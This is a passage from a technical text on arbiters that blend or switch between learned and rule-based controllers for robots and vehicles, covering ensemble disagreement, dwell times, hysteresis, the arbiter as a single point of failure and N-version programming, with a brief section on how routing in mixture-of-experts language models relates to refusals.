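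Blending safe proposals is sound when the safe actions form a *convex* set, which means that every action between two safe ones is also safe. The barrier condition for the braking robot produces such a set because it puts an upper limit on acceleration, and the average of two accelerations below the limit is also below it. Safe routes around a pallet do not form a convex set, because unsafe routes lie between them. In such cases the arbiter has to pick one expert, or at least check the blended action before executing it.

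The arbiter also has to pick one action when no intermediate action exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that can speed up, hold its speed, slow down, or change lanes to the left or right. A rule based on safe following distances determines which of up to 11 learned networks are active. The tests took the other cars' positions directly from the simulator, so they don't show how well the rule works with sensor errors.

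Convexity doesn't guarantee a safe blend if one of the proposals is unsafe. When the pallet was 2.25 metres away, the barrier condition required the robot to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. If the baseline brakes at 1 m/s² and a learned policy with weight $w$ accelerates at 1 m/s², the blended acceleration is $2w - 1$, so $w$ can be at most 0.25. At 2 metres it must be zero. Including a trusted controller among the experts therefore doesn't provide the protection of Simplex. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) describes a driving system in which a learned gate combines a learned expert, an expert that carries over recent manoeuvres and a rule-based safety expert. Even if the rules can ensure that the safety expert's own proposal is safe, they can't ensure that a blend is safe when that expert has only a fifth of the weight.

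Another approach is to average the experts' probabilities instead of their actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i p_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

The robot then draws an action from this distribution and goes left or right, never straight ahead, as long as it keeps to its choice instead of drawing again at every step. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that relying on a single expert is brittle when mistakes can't be undone, and that mixing probabilities keeps an option available when one expert wrongly rules it out. This makes sense for the paper's problem, a search for a controller, where the danger is overlooking a path. In a running robot, mixing also keeps bad options available. If an expert with 5 percent of the weight always proposes a harmful action, the robot has a 64 percent chance of executing it at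 least once in 20 independent draws.

Switching between single experts can also reduce performance. In an example in *SAC-MoE* (2025), a simulated vehicle behaves differently in different parts of its workspace. Switching abruptly between two policies, each trained for one kind of behaviour, earned less reward than using one of them throughout, because the switches interrupted each policy's sequence of actions before it was complete.

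### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble's spread indicates how far its members disagree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formulas for models that predict what will happen next, and they work equally well for proposed actions. For $M$ models with outputs $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the mean and spread are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m, \qquad u = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert f_m - \mu \rVert^2$$

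The arbiter executes the mean action while $u$ is below a threshold and switches to the baseline when $u$ exceeds it. This assumes that models trained on the same task agree where they had plenty of data and diverge where they had little.

Suppose five models each propose a speed for the warehouse robot, and the threshold is 0.05. All the numbers are invented.

| Scene | Proposed speeds (m/s) | Mean | Spread | In control |
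|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.004 | Ensemble |
| Person kneeling on the floor | 0.2, 1.6, 0.9, 1.9, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.436 | Baseline |
| Closed glass door | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.004 | Ensemble |

The mean is the same in the first two scenes, so the arbiter can detect the problem in the second only from the spread. The training data contained no glass doors, and in the third scene all five models treat the door as an open aisle. The spread is as low as in the clear aisle, and the robot drives into the door at 2 m/s.

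If $y$ is the correct output, the models' average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 = (\mu - y)^2 + u$$

For the glass door, where the correct speed is 0, this is 4.004 = 4 + 0.004. Disagreement measures only the second part and gives no information about an error that all the models share. If each model's error averages zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected spread is

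$$\sigma^2 (1-\rho)\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

With five models and independent errors, the expected spread is $0.8\sigma^2$ and the mean's expected squared error is $0.2\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls to $0.08\sigma^2$ while the squared error rises to $0.92\sigma^2$, so the warning is ten times weaker even though the ensemble's action is less accurate. Adding more models hardly helps, because the expected spread cannot exceed $0.1\sigma^2$ at this correlation.

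Engineers therefore try to make the models differ. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, trained 15 networks to control a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory. Each started from different random values and learned from a random quarter of 4,000 example runs. But software had generated all 4,000 from 10 human demonstrations per task, so all 15 networks are likely to share any gap in those demonstrations. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method for robot policies that takes less computation. The method slightly alters some of a trained policy's weights to create several variants, then measures how much their actions differ. Because these variants all come from one trained network, they would probably agree on any mistake it had learned firmly.

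### Setting the threshold

Jones and colleagues set their threshold at a chosen percentile of the disagreement readings from successful runs. At the 95th percentile, for example, about 5 percent of those readings exceed the threshold. To avoid reacting to brief spikes, the arbiter switches to a rule-based backup only if the readings exceed the threshold several times within a short window, for more than two of the arm's seven action components. This limits false alarms but doesn't set a limit on missed failures.

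*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns electricity networks, starts from the learned policy's failures instead. It uses separate calibration data to find critical states, judged by how far the learned policy falls short of a reference policy. It then sets the threshold low enough that only a small, chosen fraction of those states go undetected. That fraction may be higher if the network later enters states unlike those in the calibration data.

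Jones and colleagues report that, in simulated tasks of lifting, moving and inserting laboratory objects, switching to the backup raised success rates and reduced safety violations compared with single learned policies. But neither way of setting the threshold tests whether the baseline can still recover. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels a metre while its arbiter waits half a second to confirm that the disagreement persists, and by then it may be too late to stop. An arbiter that relies on disagreement therefore still needs to check that the robot is within the recoverable set.

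Policies may also disagree because there are two good options. If half of the models pass the pallet on the left and half on the right, the spread is high even though both routes are safe. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) uses this kind of disagreement to decide when a person should steer. A simulated robot arm has to grasp one of several objects while avoiding an obstacle, and each of its sub-policies heads for a different object. Training rewards the arbiter for following the person when the sub-policies point in clearly different directions, and for following the robot when they agree.

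With a simulated user who always pointed straight at the target, this arbiter collided in 2 of 15 runs. An arbiter trained without the disagreement term collided in 9, and the user alone collided in 7. Fifteen runs are too few to establish that the arbiter improves on the user alone, and no real people took part.

A disagreement measure can even miss such a split. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains five networks and measures only their disagreement along the direction of the action $a$ being evaluated, as $a^{\top}\Sigma a$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the networks' proposals vary. Suppose half the proposals steer hard left and half hard right, all at the same speed. Driving straight ahead has no steering component, so its measured uncertainty is zero, even if it leads into the pallet. The paper uses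 the measure as a training reward, not to trigger a fallback, but a policy trained this way could be rewarded for driving straight, which none of the networks proposed.

### Whether mixtures are safer than their parts

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence. For each of three simulated systems, they used reinforcement learning to set the weights of two existing controllers in each state, with a large penalty for leaving the safe region and a reward for saving energy. They measured the percentage of 500 random starting states from which the system stayed safe.

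| System | Better single controller | Learned switching | Learned mixing | Single network trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 85.0 | 88.4 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Three-variable system | 91.0 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 84.0 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

The mixture was safer than either controller on all three systems. It was also safer than switching, although the gap on the three-variable system is only seven starting states and could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue that the best mixture can't be worse than the best switching policy, because a mixture can always give one controller all the weight. This argument applies to the reward they optimized, which includes energy use as well as safety. Their weights can also be negative or add up to more than one, so the command can go beyond both proposals, and convexity doesn't guarantee a safe command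 even when both proposals are safe.

The mixture still failed from 1 to 2 percent of starting states, and existing tools couldn't verify it. Wang and colleagues then trained a single network to imitate it, adding disturbances during training to make the network's response smoother. For the oscillator, they computed a set of states that the system never leaves when this network controls it, and all 1,500 simulated runs from that set stayed safe. Used this way, a mixture helps produce a verifiable policy that could serve as the baseline in a Simplex system.

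*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (Ikemoto, 2025) trained three experts to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum, each for a different combination of mass and friction, and measured only reward. The arbiter compares each observed movement with the predictions of each expert's simulation, and every five control steps it shifts weight towards the experts whose simulations predict best. Because there is no trained gate, engineers can add or remove experts without retraining one. When the pendulum is nearly still, friction has almost no effect, so two simulations can predict equally well. A hard switch might then flip back and forth between their experts, whereas the blend changes smoothly.

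The blend's total reward exceeded the chosen minimum for all 380 combinations of mass and friction tested. A single policy trained on random combinations fell below that minimum for some of the 380, even when given the true values. But the reward only penalizes distance from upright, speed and effort, and the test had no safety limit. Ikemoto also notes that his mathematical guarantee covers the prediction error that the weights are based on, not the stability of the pendulum. Averaging could fail even in this task, since a hanging pendulum can swing up either way and two experts might push in opposite directions. All the tests with fixed mass and friction started from the same hanging position, and the blend still reached the minimum.

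Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, did measure safety. Their simulated racing car has to overtake a slower car. One conventional controller follows a planned racing line, and another steers towards open space in the LiDAR scan. A learned gate sets a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the second controller, 30 times a second:

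$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{line}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{gap}}$$

The gate operates only when another car is blocking the way. Otherwise the car follows the racing line. A separate monitor stops the car if the space ahead is too small or the sensor data are too old. Training rewards the gate for progress, speed and overtaking, and penalizes it for collisions, small clearances and rapid changes in $\alpha$.

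With normal sensing on a track not used in training, the car overtook successfully in all 10 runs. A planner that simulates several steering angles and picks the best succeeded in 9 and ran out of time in the other. Neither collided, so this test shows no difference in safety. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel then added 5 centimetres of random noise to the LiDAR readings, delayed them by 0.2 seconds, and dropped 30 percent of scans. They also inserted false obstacles 10 centimetres ahead, with a probability of 0, 20 or 40 percent per scan, and ran each setting 30 times.

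As false obstacles became more common, the arbiter's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than the planner's. The planner usually failed because it ran out of time or stayed too close to the other car (less than 35 centimetres of clearance for three control steps in a row). The paper suggests that false readings made the planner reject good routes, while the gate used summary measurements that were less sensitive to single errors.

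These results show that the whole system handled bad sensor data better than one alternative did. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel never tested either conventional controller alone, so the results don't show that blending made the system safer than its parts. They also acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of the gate's smoothing, its restriction to overtaking, and the safety monitor, so the monitor may account for some of the safety. The gate's slowest update took 47 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between commands, so commands could sometimes arrive late.

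### Experts inside language models

Researchers have asked whether language models with mixture-of-experts layers rely on a few experts to refuse harmful requests. If they did, their safety would depend on a small part of the network. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that in one model, most experts were selected equally often for harmful and harmless prompts, but a few showed large differences, which fits earlier descriptions of "safety experts". However, most of this apparent concentration disappeared when the count included every expert the router selected for each token.

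*RARE* (2026) suggests that the router responds mainly to the subject of a request. Changing a response from refusal to compliance altered the routing much less than changing the request did. Translation, coding and harmful requests each had a distinct routing pattern, and translation and coding requests kept theirs when added wording made the model refuse. An expert that is active on harmful prompts may therefore be handling their topic, not producing the refusal. This makes it risky to treat such an expert as a separate safety component, as engineers can treat the baseline in a Simplex system.

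## Why switching between safe policies can itself be unsafe

An arbiter that picks one policy at a time avoids the bad averages that blending can produce. But alternating between two policies can make a system unstable, even if each policy keeps it stable when run alone.

### Two stable policies that are unstable together

Suppose the state of a system consists of two errors, $x$ and $y$, which should both be zero. At every step, the policy in control multiplies the state by a matrix:

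$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Policy 1 turns $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ and then, on its second step, into $(0, 0)$. Policy 2 turns $(x, y)$ into $(0, 2x)$ and then into $(0, 0)$. Either policy alone removes both errors in two steps from any starting state. But if the arbiter alternates between them, starting with policy 2 in state (1, 0), the errors grow:

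$$(1,0) \to (0,2) \to (4,0) \to (0,8) \to (16,0)$$

Switching policies at every step makes the state grow by a factor of 4 every two steps, so it passes a million after 20 steps. Each policy doubles one error and moves it to where the same policy would erase it on the next step, but the other policy takes over first and doubles the error again.

*Joint spectral radius and forbidden products* (2024) uses the same pair of matrices with 1 in place of 2, so alternating between them neither enlarges nor shrinks the state. The *joint spectral radius* is the fastest long-run growth per step that any order of switching can produce. It is 1 for that pair and 2 for the pair above. If it is below 1, every order of switching is safe. Each policy alone has a growth rate of zero in both pairs, so testing the policies separately would not reveal the risk of switching between them.

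Testing policies separately can also make a stable combination look unstable. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, note that switching can sometimes stabilize systems that are individually unstable. For example, suppose that at each step one policy doubles the error $x$ and divides the error $y$ by ten, and another does the reverse. Each policy alone lets one error grow forever, but alternating them divides both errors by five every two steps. Shorten and colleagues also cite proofs that determining whether a switched system is stable is, in general, computationally very hard and, in some forms, undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting how often the arbiter switches.

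### How long a policy has to stay in control

The simplest limit on switching is a dwell time, the minimum time the arbiter must keep one policy before switching to another. Two steps are enough in the matrix example, because each policy then finishes removing the errors before the other takes over.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, derive a condition for more general systems. They assume that each policy, running alone, keeps the size of the state within

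$$\lVert x_t \rVert \le \kappa \rho^t \lVert x_0 \rVert + \beta W$$

after $t$ steps. The constant $\kappa$, which is at least 1, allows for overshoot, since a deviation may grow before it shrinks. The constant $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the bound on the initial deviation shrinks at each step. $W$ is the size of the largest disturbance, and $\beta$ measures how strongly disturbances affect the state.

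Leaving disturbances aside, a policy that stays in control for $\tau$ steps multiplies the deviation it inherited by at most $\kappa\rho^\tau$. The deviation therefore shrinks from one switch to the next if $\kappa\rho^\tau < 1$, or

$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log (1/\rho)}$$

With $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 15.3, so the dwell time must be at least 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds if the arbiter decides every tenth of a second. After 16 steps the deviation is at least 7 percent smaller than at the last switch, whereas after 15 it could still be 3 percent larger.

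A shorter dwell time may work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two matrices satisfy the bound with $\kappa = 4$ and $\rho = 0.5$. For these values the formula gives a dwell time of 3 steps, but 2 are enough.

Disturbances are a reason to wait longer than the minimum. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the state then never exceeds

$$\kappa \lVert x_0 \rVert + \left(\frac{\kappa}{1 - \kappa\rho^\tau} + 1\right)\beta W$$

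With the same two constants, the factor in front of $\beta W$ is about 69 for a dwell time of 16 steps, 14 for 20 steps and 7 for 30. Even a finite limit may be too large to be safe. If the warehouse robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path and is 0.3 metres off when the arbiter switches, an overshoot factor of 5 means it could drift as far as 1.5 metres from the path. The arbiter therefore needs to check that the robot stays in the recoverable set.

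### Learning which controller to use

Nakamura and colleagues build the dwell time into an arbiter that learns which of $N$ controllers has the lowest cost. Costs and disturbances change over time, and the arbiter receives each step's cost function only after acting.

It starts with an established method called Hedge, which gives each controller a weight that falls exponentially with the total cost $C_i$ it would have incurred so far:

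$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta C_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\eta C_k}}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly costs affect the weights. If two controllers have total costs of 10 and 12 and $\eta$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Hedge uses these weights as probabilities and normally makes a new random choice of controller at every step, so with two equally weighted controllers it would switch on about half of steps.

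*Lazy sampling* reduces this switching. Suppose the weights of controllers 1 and 2 move from 0.50 each to 0.55 and 0.45. If controller 1 is in control, it stays. If controller 2 is in control, it stays with probability 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and otherwise the arbiter switches to controller 1, whose weight has risen. The overall chance of a switch is 5 percent, and the probability of selecting each controller still equals its Hedge weight. Nakamura and colleagues prove that no method can match those probabilities with a lower chance of switching.

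Two switches could still happen close together, so a *dwell-time filter* keeps the current controller for $\tau$ steps after each switch, even if lazy sampling selects a different one.

Nakamura and colleagues judge performance by *regret*, the arbiter's expected total cost minus that of the single controller that would have been cheapest over the whole period. Over $T$ steps it is at most

$$\frac{\log N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T \Delta}{4}\left[\alpha + \Delta\left(\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

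where $\Delta$ bounds the difference between two controllers' costs in one step, and $\alpha$ bounds the extra cost of one switch while the system settles. A small $\eta$ means fewer switches but slower learning. The term with $\tau$ is the price of the filter, which can keep an outdated choice in control for up to $\tau$ steps.

If $\eta$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / T}$, the bound grows as $\sqrt{T \log N}$. Running the arbiter four times as long doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per step halves. Going from 4 controllers to 40 raises the bound by 63 percent. But regret compares the arbiter only with the best single controller, so an arbiter can have low regret and still perform poorly if all the controllers are poor.

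### What the arbiter must know about controllers it didn't run

Hedge needs every controller's cost at every step, although only one controller runs. Nakamura and colleagues' arbiter gets these costs by simulating each controller from the same starting state under the disturbances that actually occurred. For example, if its model predicted that the robot would be at 2.0 metres and the robot is at 2.1, the arbiter treats the 0.1-metre difference as a disturbance and adds it to every controller's next simulated position. It then applies the cost function to each simulated state and action.

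This requires measuring the full state and having a model that separates the effects of disturbances from the effects of actions. The arbiter must also learn the whole cost function after each step, including the cost of actions it didn't take. That is realistic when the unknown part is something like an electricity price, because the arbiter can calculate the cost of any action from the price.

The disturbances also have to be independent of the arbiter's choices. If a person steps aside because the robot swerves, the simulation would still have the person step aside when the robot brakes instead, which may be wrong. This requirement is hard to satisfy in a warehouse because people respond to nearby robots all the time.

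All the controllers must satisfy the stability bound with known constants. Two runs of the same controller under the same disturbances must also converge, even from different starting states. Otherwise the simulated costs would be a poor guide to the real ones, because a controller that takes over starts from the state its predecessor left. Nakamura and colleagues argue that engineers who know the system can exclude destabilizing controllers in advance. If the controller is a neural network, however, engineers may have no proven values of $\kappa$ and $\rho$ to use.

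*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) makes weaker assumptions. The system is unknown, and some candidate policies may destabilize it. At least one must stabilize it, but it is not known which. The algorithm still keeps the system stable, in the sense that bounded disturbances have bounded effects, and its average regret tends to zero.

The arbiter in that setting observes only the cost of what it did, which is called *bandit feedback*. When switching is costly, the best achievable regret with bandit feedback grows roughly as $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}$ over $T$ steps with $N$ controllers. Ignoring constants and the number of controllers, regret after a million steps is 10,000, compared with 1,000 when the arbiter knows every controller's cost.

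Other methods count switches explicitly. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate*, add a fixed penalty to the regret for every switch. A penalty alone discourages frequent switching but doesn't rule out two switches in quick succession. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Learn and Control while Switching*, study a system that switches between sets of motors or other actuators while learning its own dynamics, and their regret bound grows with the number of switches. In one application, the system switches at random, as often as stability allows, to hide its behaviour from an attacker.

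Nakamura and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated system with two state variables, four controllers and a dwell time of 7 steps. The matrices they give for two of the controllers show the same problem as the earlier example. In the long run, one controller alone halves the deviation at each step and the other alone reduces it by about a quarter, but alternating them at every step increases it by about 18 percent every two steps.

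In the first experiment, the cost function switched at random between two versions. Over 500 trials, the algorithm had much lower average regret than a bandit method. The bandit method had less information, so the result mostly shows how much the extra information helps. Removing either lazy sampling or the dwell-time filter made little difference.

A second experiment used a sequence of costs designed to make the arbiter alternate between the two incompatible controllers. Over 300 trials, the version without the filter had far larger deviations and regret, while the full algorithm kept both small. An engineer who had run only the first experiment could have concluded that the filter was unnecessary.

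### When the arbiter can't wait

A dwell time becomes dangerous if it also delays an emergency switch. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 m/s and the arbiter has just given control to a learned policy with a dwell time of 16 steps. If a pallet then comes into view 4 metres ahead, the robot could travel 3.2 metres before the baseline takes over, and it would need another 2 metres to stop. It would hit the pallet, although immediate braking would have stopped it with 2 metres to spare.

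The wait can be even worse in nonlinear systems. Hespanha and Morse (1999) warn in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that a forced dwell time can lead to *finite escape*, in which the state becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if a deviation grows at a rate equal to its own square, it goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every controller is stable from every state, but a Simplex arbiter can't assume this about a learned policy.

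The usual solution is to let the arbiter switch to the baseline at any moment but make it wait before switching back. If policy 2 in the matrix example is the baseline and always keeps control for two steps, both errors reach zero however abruptly it took over. *The length of switching intervals of a stable linear system* (2022) allows for such differences by giving each mode of a system its own minimum duration.

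After an early switch, the arbiter still has to stay longer with the next policy. Suppose a learned policy and the baseline both satisfy the stability bound with $\kappa = 5$ and $\rho = 0.9$. If the learned policy runs for $s$ steps and the baseline then runs for $b$, the deviation changes by a factor of at most $25 \times 0.9^{s+b}$, which is below 1 only if $s+b$ is at least 31. If an emergency ends the learned policy's turn after 3 steps, the baseline should therefore run for at least 28.

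Hespanha and Morse generalize this idea with an *average dwell time* $\tau_D$. In any period of length $t$, the number of switches may be at most

$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau_D}$$

where $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts. They prove that switching between stable linear systems is safe in the long run for any $N_0$, provided that $\tau_D$ is large enough. In the short run, a burst can still do harm. With an overshoot factor of 5, three switches in quick succession could multiply the deviation by up to 125 before it starts to shrink.

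A learned policy may itself be unstable. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems with Both Stable and Unstable Subsystems* (2021) studies systems with two state variables that switch between a stable and an unstable mode. It combines a maximum stay in the unstable mode, called the *flee time*, with a minimum stay in the stable mode that depends on the flee time. For example, a learned policy might increase the deviation by 20 percent per step. If the baseline has the same constants as before, it needs 24 steps to return the deviation to its original size after 5 steps under the learned policy, and 33 steps after 10.

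Under the asymmetric rule, false alarms take substantial time away from the learned policy. If a false alarm occurs after every 100 steps of learned control and the baseline then runs for 16 steps, the baseline is in control about 14 percent of the time for no benefit.

### Rapid switching at a safety boundary

Suppose the arbiter uses the edge of the recoverable set both to take control from the learned policy and to give it back. The learned policy accelerates towards a pallet, so the baseline takes over and brakes. One step later the robot is just inside the set again, the arbiter returns control, and the cycle repeats, perhaps several times a second. Engineers call this *chattering*. It jerks the robot back and forth, and such frequent switching can make two policies unstable together even if each is stable on its own.

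*Hysteresis* prevents this by using a different threshold for switching in each direction, as the pendulum arbiter of Nesti and colleagues does. Designers should create the gap by moving the threshold for returning to the learned policy inward, so that it never delays an emergency switch.

Hysteresis can also slow down switching between ordinary candidates. In Hespanha and Morse's design, each of $m$ controllers comes with a model of the system, and the arbiter keeps a running total of each model's squared prediction errors, in which old errors fade at a rate set by $\lambda$. It switches only when the current model's total is at least $1 + h$ times that of the best one. They prove that the resulting average dwell time is at least

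$$\tau_D = \frac{\log(1+h)}{2\lambda m}$$

With three controllers, $\lambda$ = 0.1 per second and $h$ = 1, this is about 1.2 seconds. The arbiter never has to keep its current choice, so it can still switch at once when the evidence changes sharply. The proof covers linear systems whose true behaviour matches one of the models.

Jäger and colleagues' arbiter for a path-following robot also uses the robot's state instead of a timer, returning control to the learned policy when the robot enters a small region around the path. They argue that stability under arbitrary switching makes a dwell time unnecessary there, but this requires every policy to reduce the same measure of deviation. The learned policy has not been proven to do this, so the robot's safety after the handover depends on the arbiter's check of each proposed action.

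Jäger and colleagues shrank the return threshold to 90 and 80 percent of its original value in the simulator with wheel slip and found no systematic effect. They attribute this to how well the recoverable set covers the return region. But even the original threshold left a gap between the thresholds for taking control and returning it, so the test provides little evidence about an arbiter with no hysteresis.

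Ordering the baselines prevents chattering between them. During a recovery, the arbiter may switch only to a baseline with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so with two baselines it can switch between them at most once. This rule needs no timer, but nothing limits how long the recovery takes. On the physical robot's tightest circular track, one intervention lasted 62.6 seconds.

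## The arbiter as a single point of failure

Timers, hysteresis and ordering rules make switching safer, but they are all part of the arbiter, so they help only while the arbiter works. A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. The argument that the arbiter is one has two premises:

1. Every action passes through the arbiter.
2. Nothing after the arbiter corrects a wrong choice.

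If both are true, the system fails at least as often as the arbiter does, and engineers can't reduce the system's failure rate below the arbiter's by adding candidate policies.

The first premise holds for nearly every design described so far. In their analysis of how faults spread through driving software, Bansal and colleagues assume that every path of information ends at one node, because such software generally produces a single command for the vehicle to execute. Brooks's layered robot is a partial exception because many small suppression points share the arbiter's job, and a fault in one affects only one signal.

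### Can anything correct a wrong choice?

The second premise is often false, because some designs add a check after the arbiter. A separate monitor can stop Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's racing car whatever the gate outputs. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering simulations and space operations in which learned models propose actions. A rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before it reaches a tool or an actuator.

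Suppose the arbiter makes one harmful choice in 1,000 and a later check catches 99 percent of those choices. If the check's misses are unrelated to the arbiter's errors, the system causes harm once in 100,000 decisions. But the misses and errors may be related. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a language model reviewing another model's output often shares that model's training and blind spots.

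The check now decides last, so it is itself a single point of failure. This is still an improvement if the check is simpler than the arbiter and therefore easier to verify. In Simplex, the arbiter is already a simple final check.

The arbiter can also correct a mistake with its next decision. If the warehouse robot's arbiter chooses ten times a second, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres after a bad choice before the arbiter chooses again. With random, independent errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, five bad choices in a row would almost never happen. But an arbiter with a bug or incorrect information about the aisle will probably make the same bad choice every time. The second premise therefore holds for persistent errors, and for single actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email.

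### The failure rate of the whole system

Suppose three learned policies each propose an unsafe action at one aisle crossing in 100, independently of one another, and the arbiter fails at one crossing in 1,000. A working arbiter always finds a safe proposal if there is one, and a failed arbiter always causes an accident. With $p$ as each policy's failure rate and $a$ as the arbiter's, the system's failure rate is

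$$a + (1-a)\,p^3 = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.001001$$

The arbiter accounts for 99.9 percent of this total. Adding a fourth policy would lower the total by about 0.1 percent, whereas halving the arbiter's failure rate would nearly halve it.

The policies' failures are unlikely to be fully independent. If they all learned from data without glass doors, one glass door can defeat all three. Let $\beta$ be the share of each policy's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. For $n$ policies the total is then approximately

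$$a + \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

With $\beta$ at 10 percent, the middle term is 0.001, as large as the arbiter's contribution, so the total roughly doubles. Adding more policies with the same weakness does not reduce that term.

| System | Failure rate per crossing |
|---|---|
| One learned policy, no arbiter | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent policies, perfect arbiter | 1 in 1,000,000 |
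| Three independent policies, arbiter fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% of policy failures shared, same arbiter | 1 in 500 |
| 10% of policy failures shared, arbiter fails 1 time in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |

In the last row, making the arbiter a hundred times more reliable only halves the total, because the common cause now dominates.

The calculation is too optimistic about working arbiters. An arbiter that follows the majority goes wrong whenever two of the three policies fail in the same way. Even if the policies fail independently, two or more fail at about 3 crossings in 10,000. The calculation may also be too pessimistic about failed arbiters. If a failed arbiter picked a policy at random, it would usually pick a safe one, and the harm from its failures would fall to 1 in 100,000. But an arbiter with faulty scores favours whichever action the scores overrate, and learning agents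 may adapt to its mistakes.

### Programs written separately can fail together

Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail at different times, so spare copies help a great deal. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't automatically apply to software, where failures come from design faults. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams independently write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Its advocates hoped that separate authors would make different mistakes.

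*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

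Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Irvine failed on 936 inputs, and one from Virginia failed on 325 of those, when about two shared failures would be expected by chance.

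Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which at limited precision can give the wrong answer in borderline cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

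Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the student programmers had worked too informally, on too small a problem and with too little testing. In a six-version experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Avizienis and colleagues had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, not faults. Two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and they found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for such shared failures. A NASA-led group tested for them in 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

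Redundancy still helped in both experiments.

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

Voting made Knight and Leveson's programs about 18 times more reliable, but the improvement would have been about 600 times if the versions had failed independently. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 30. Abandoning redundancy would still have given up a large gain, and Knight and Leveson wrote that their result doesn't mean N-version programming is ineffective.

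Critics objected that Knight and Leveson counted the system as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, although the voter outputs a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree on one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is right for a program that must always answer. The objection matters more for an arbiter with a trusted baseline, because it can switch to the baseline when the versions disagree, so only mistakes the versions agree on get through.

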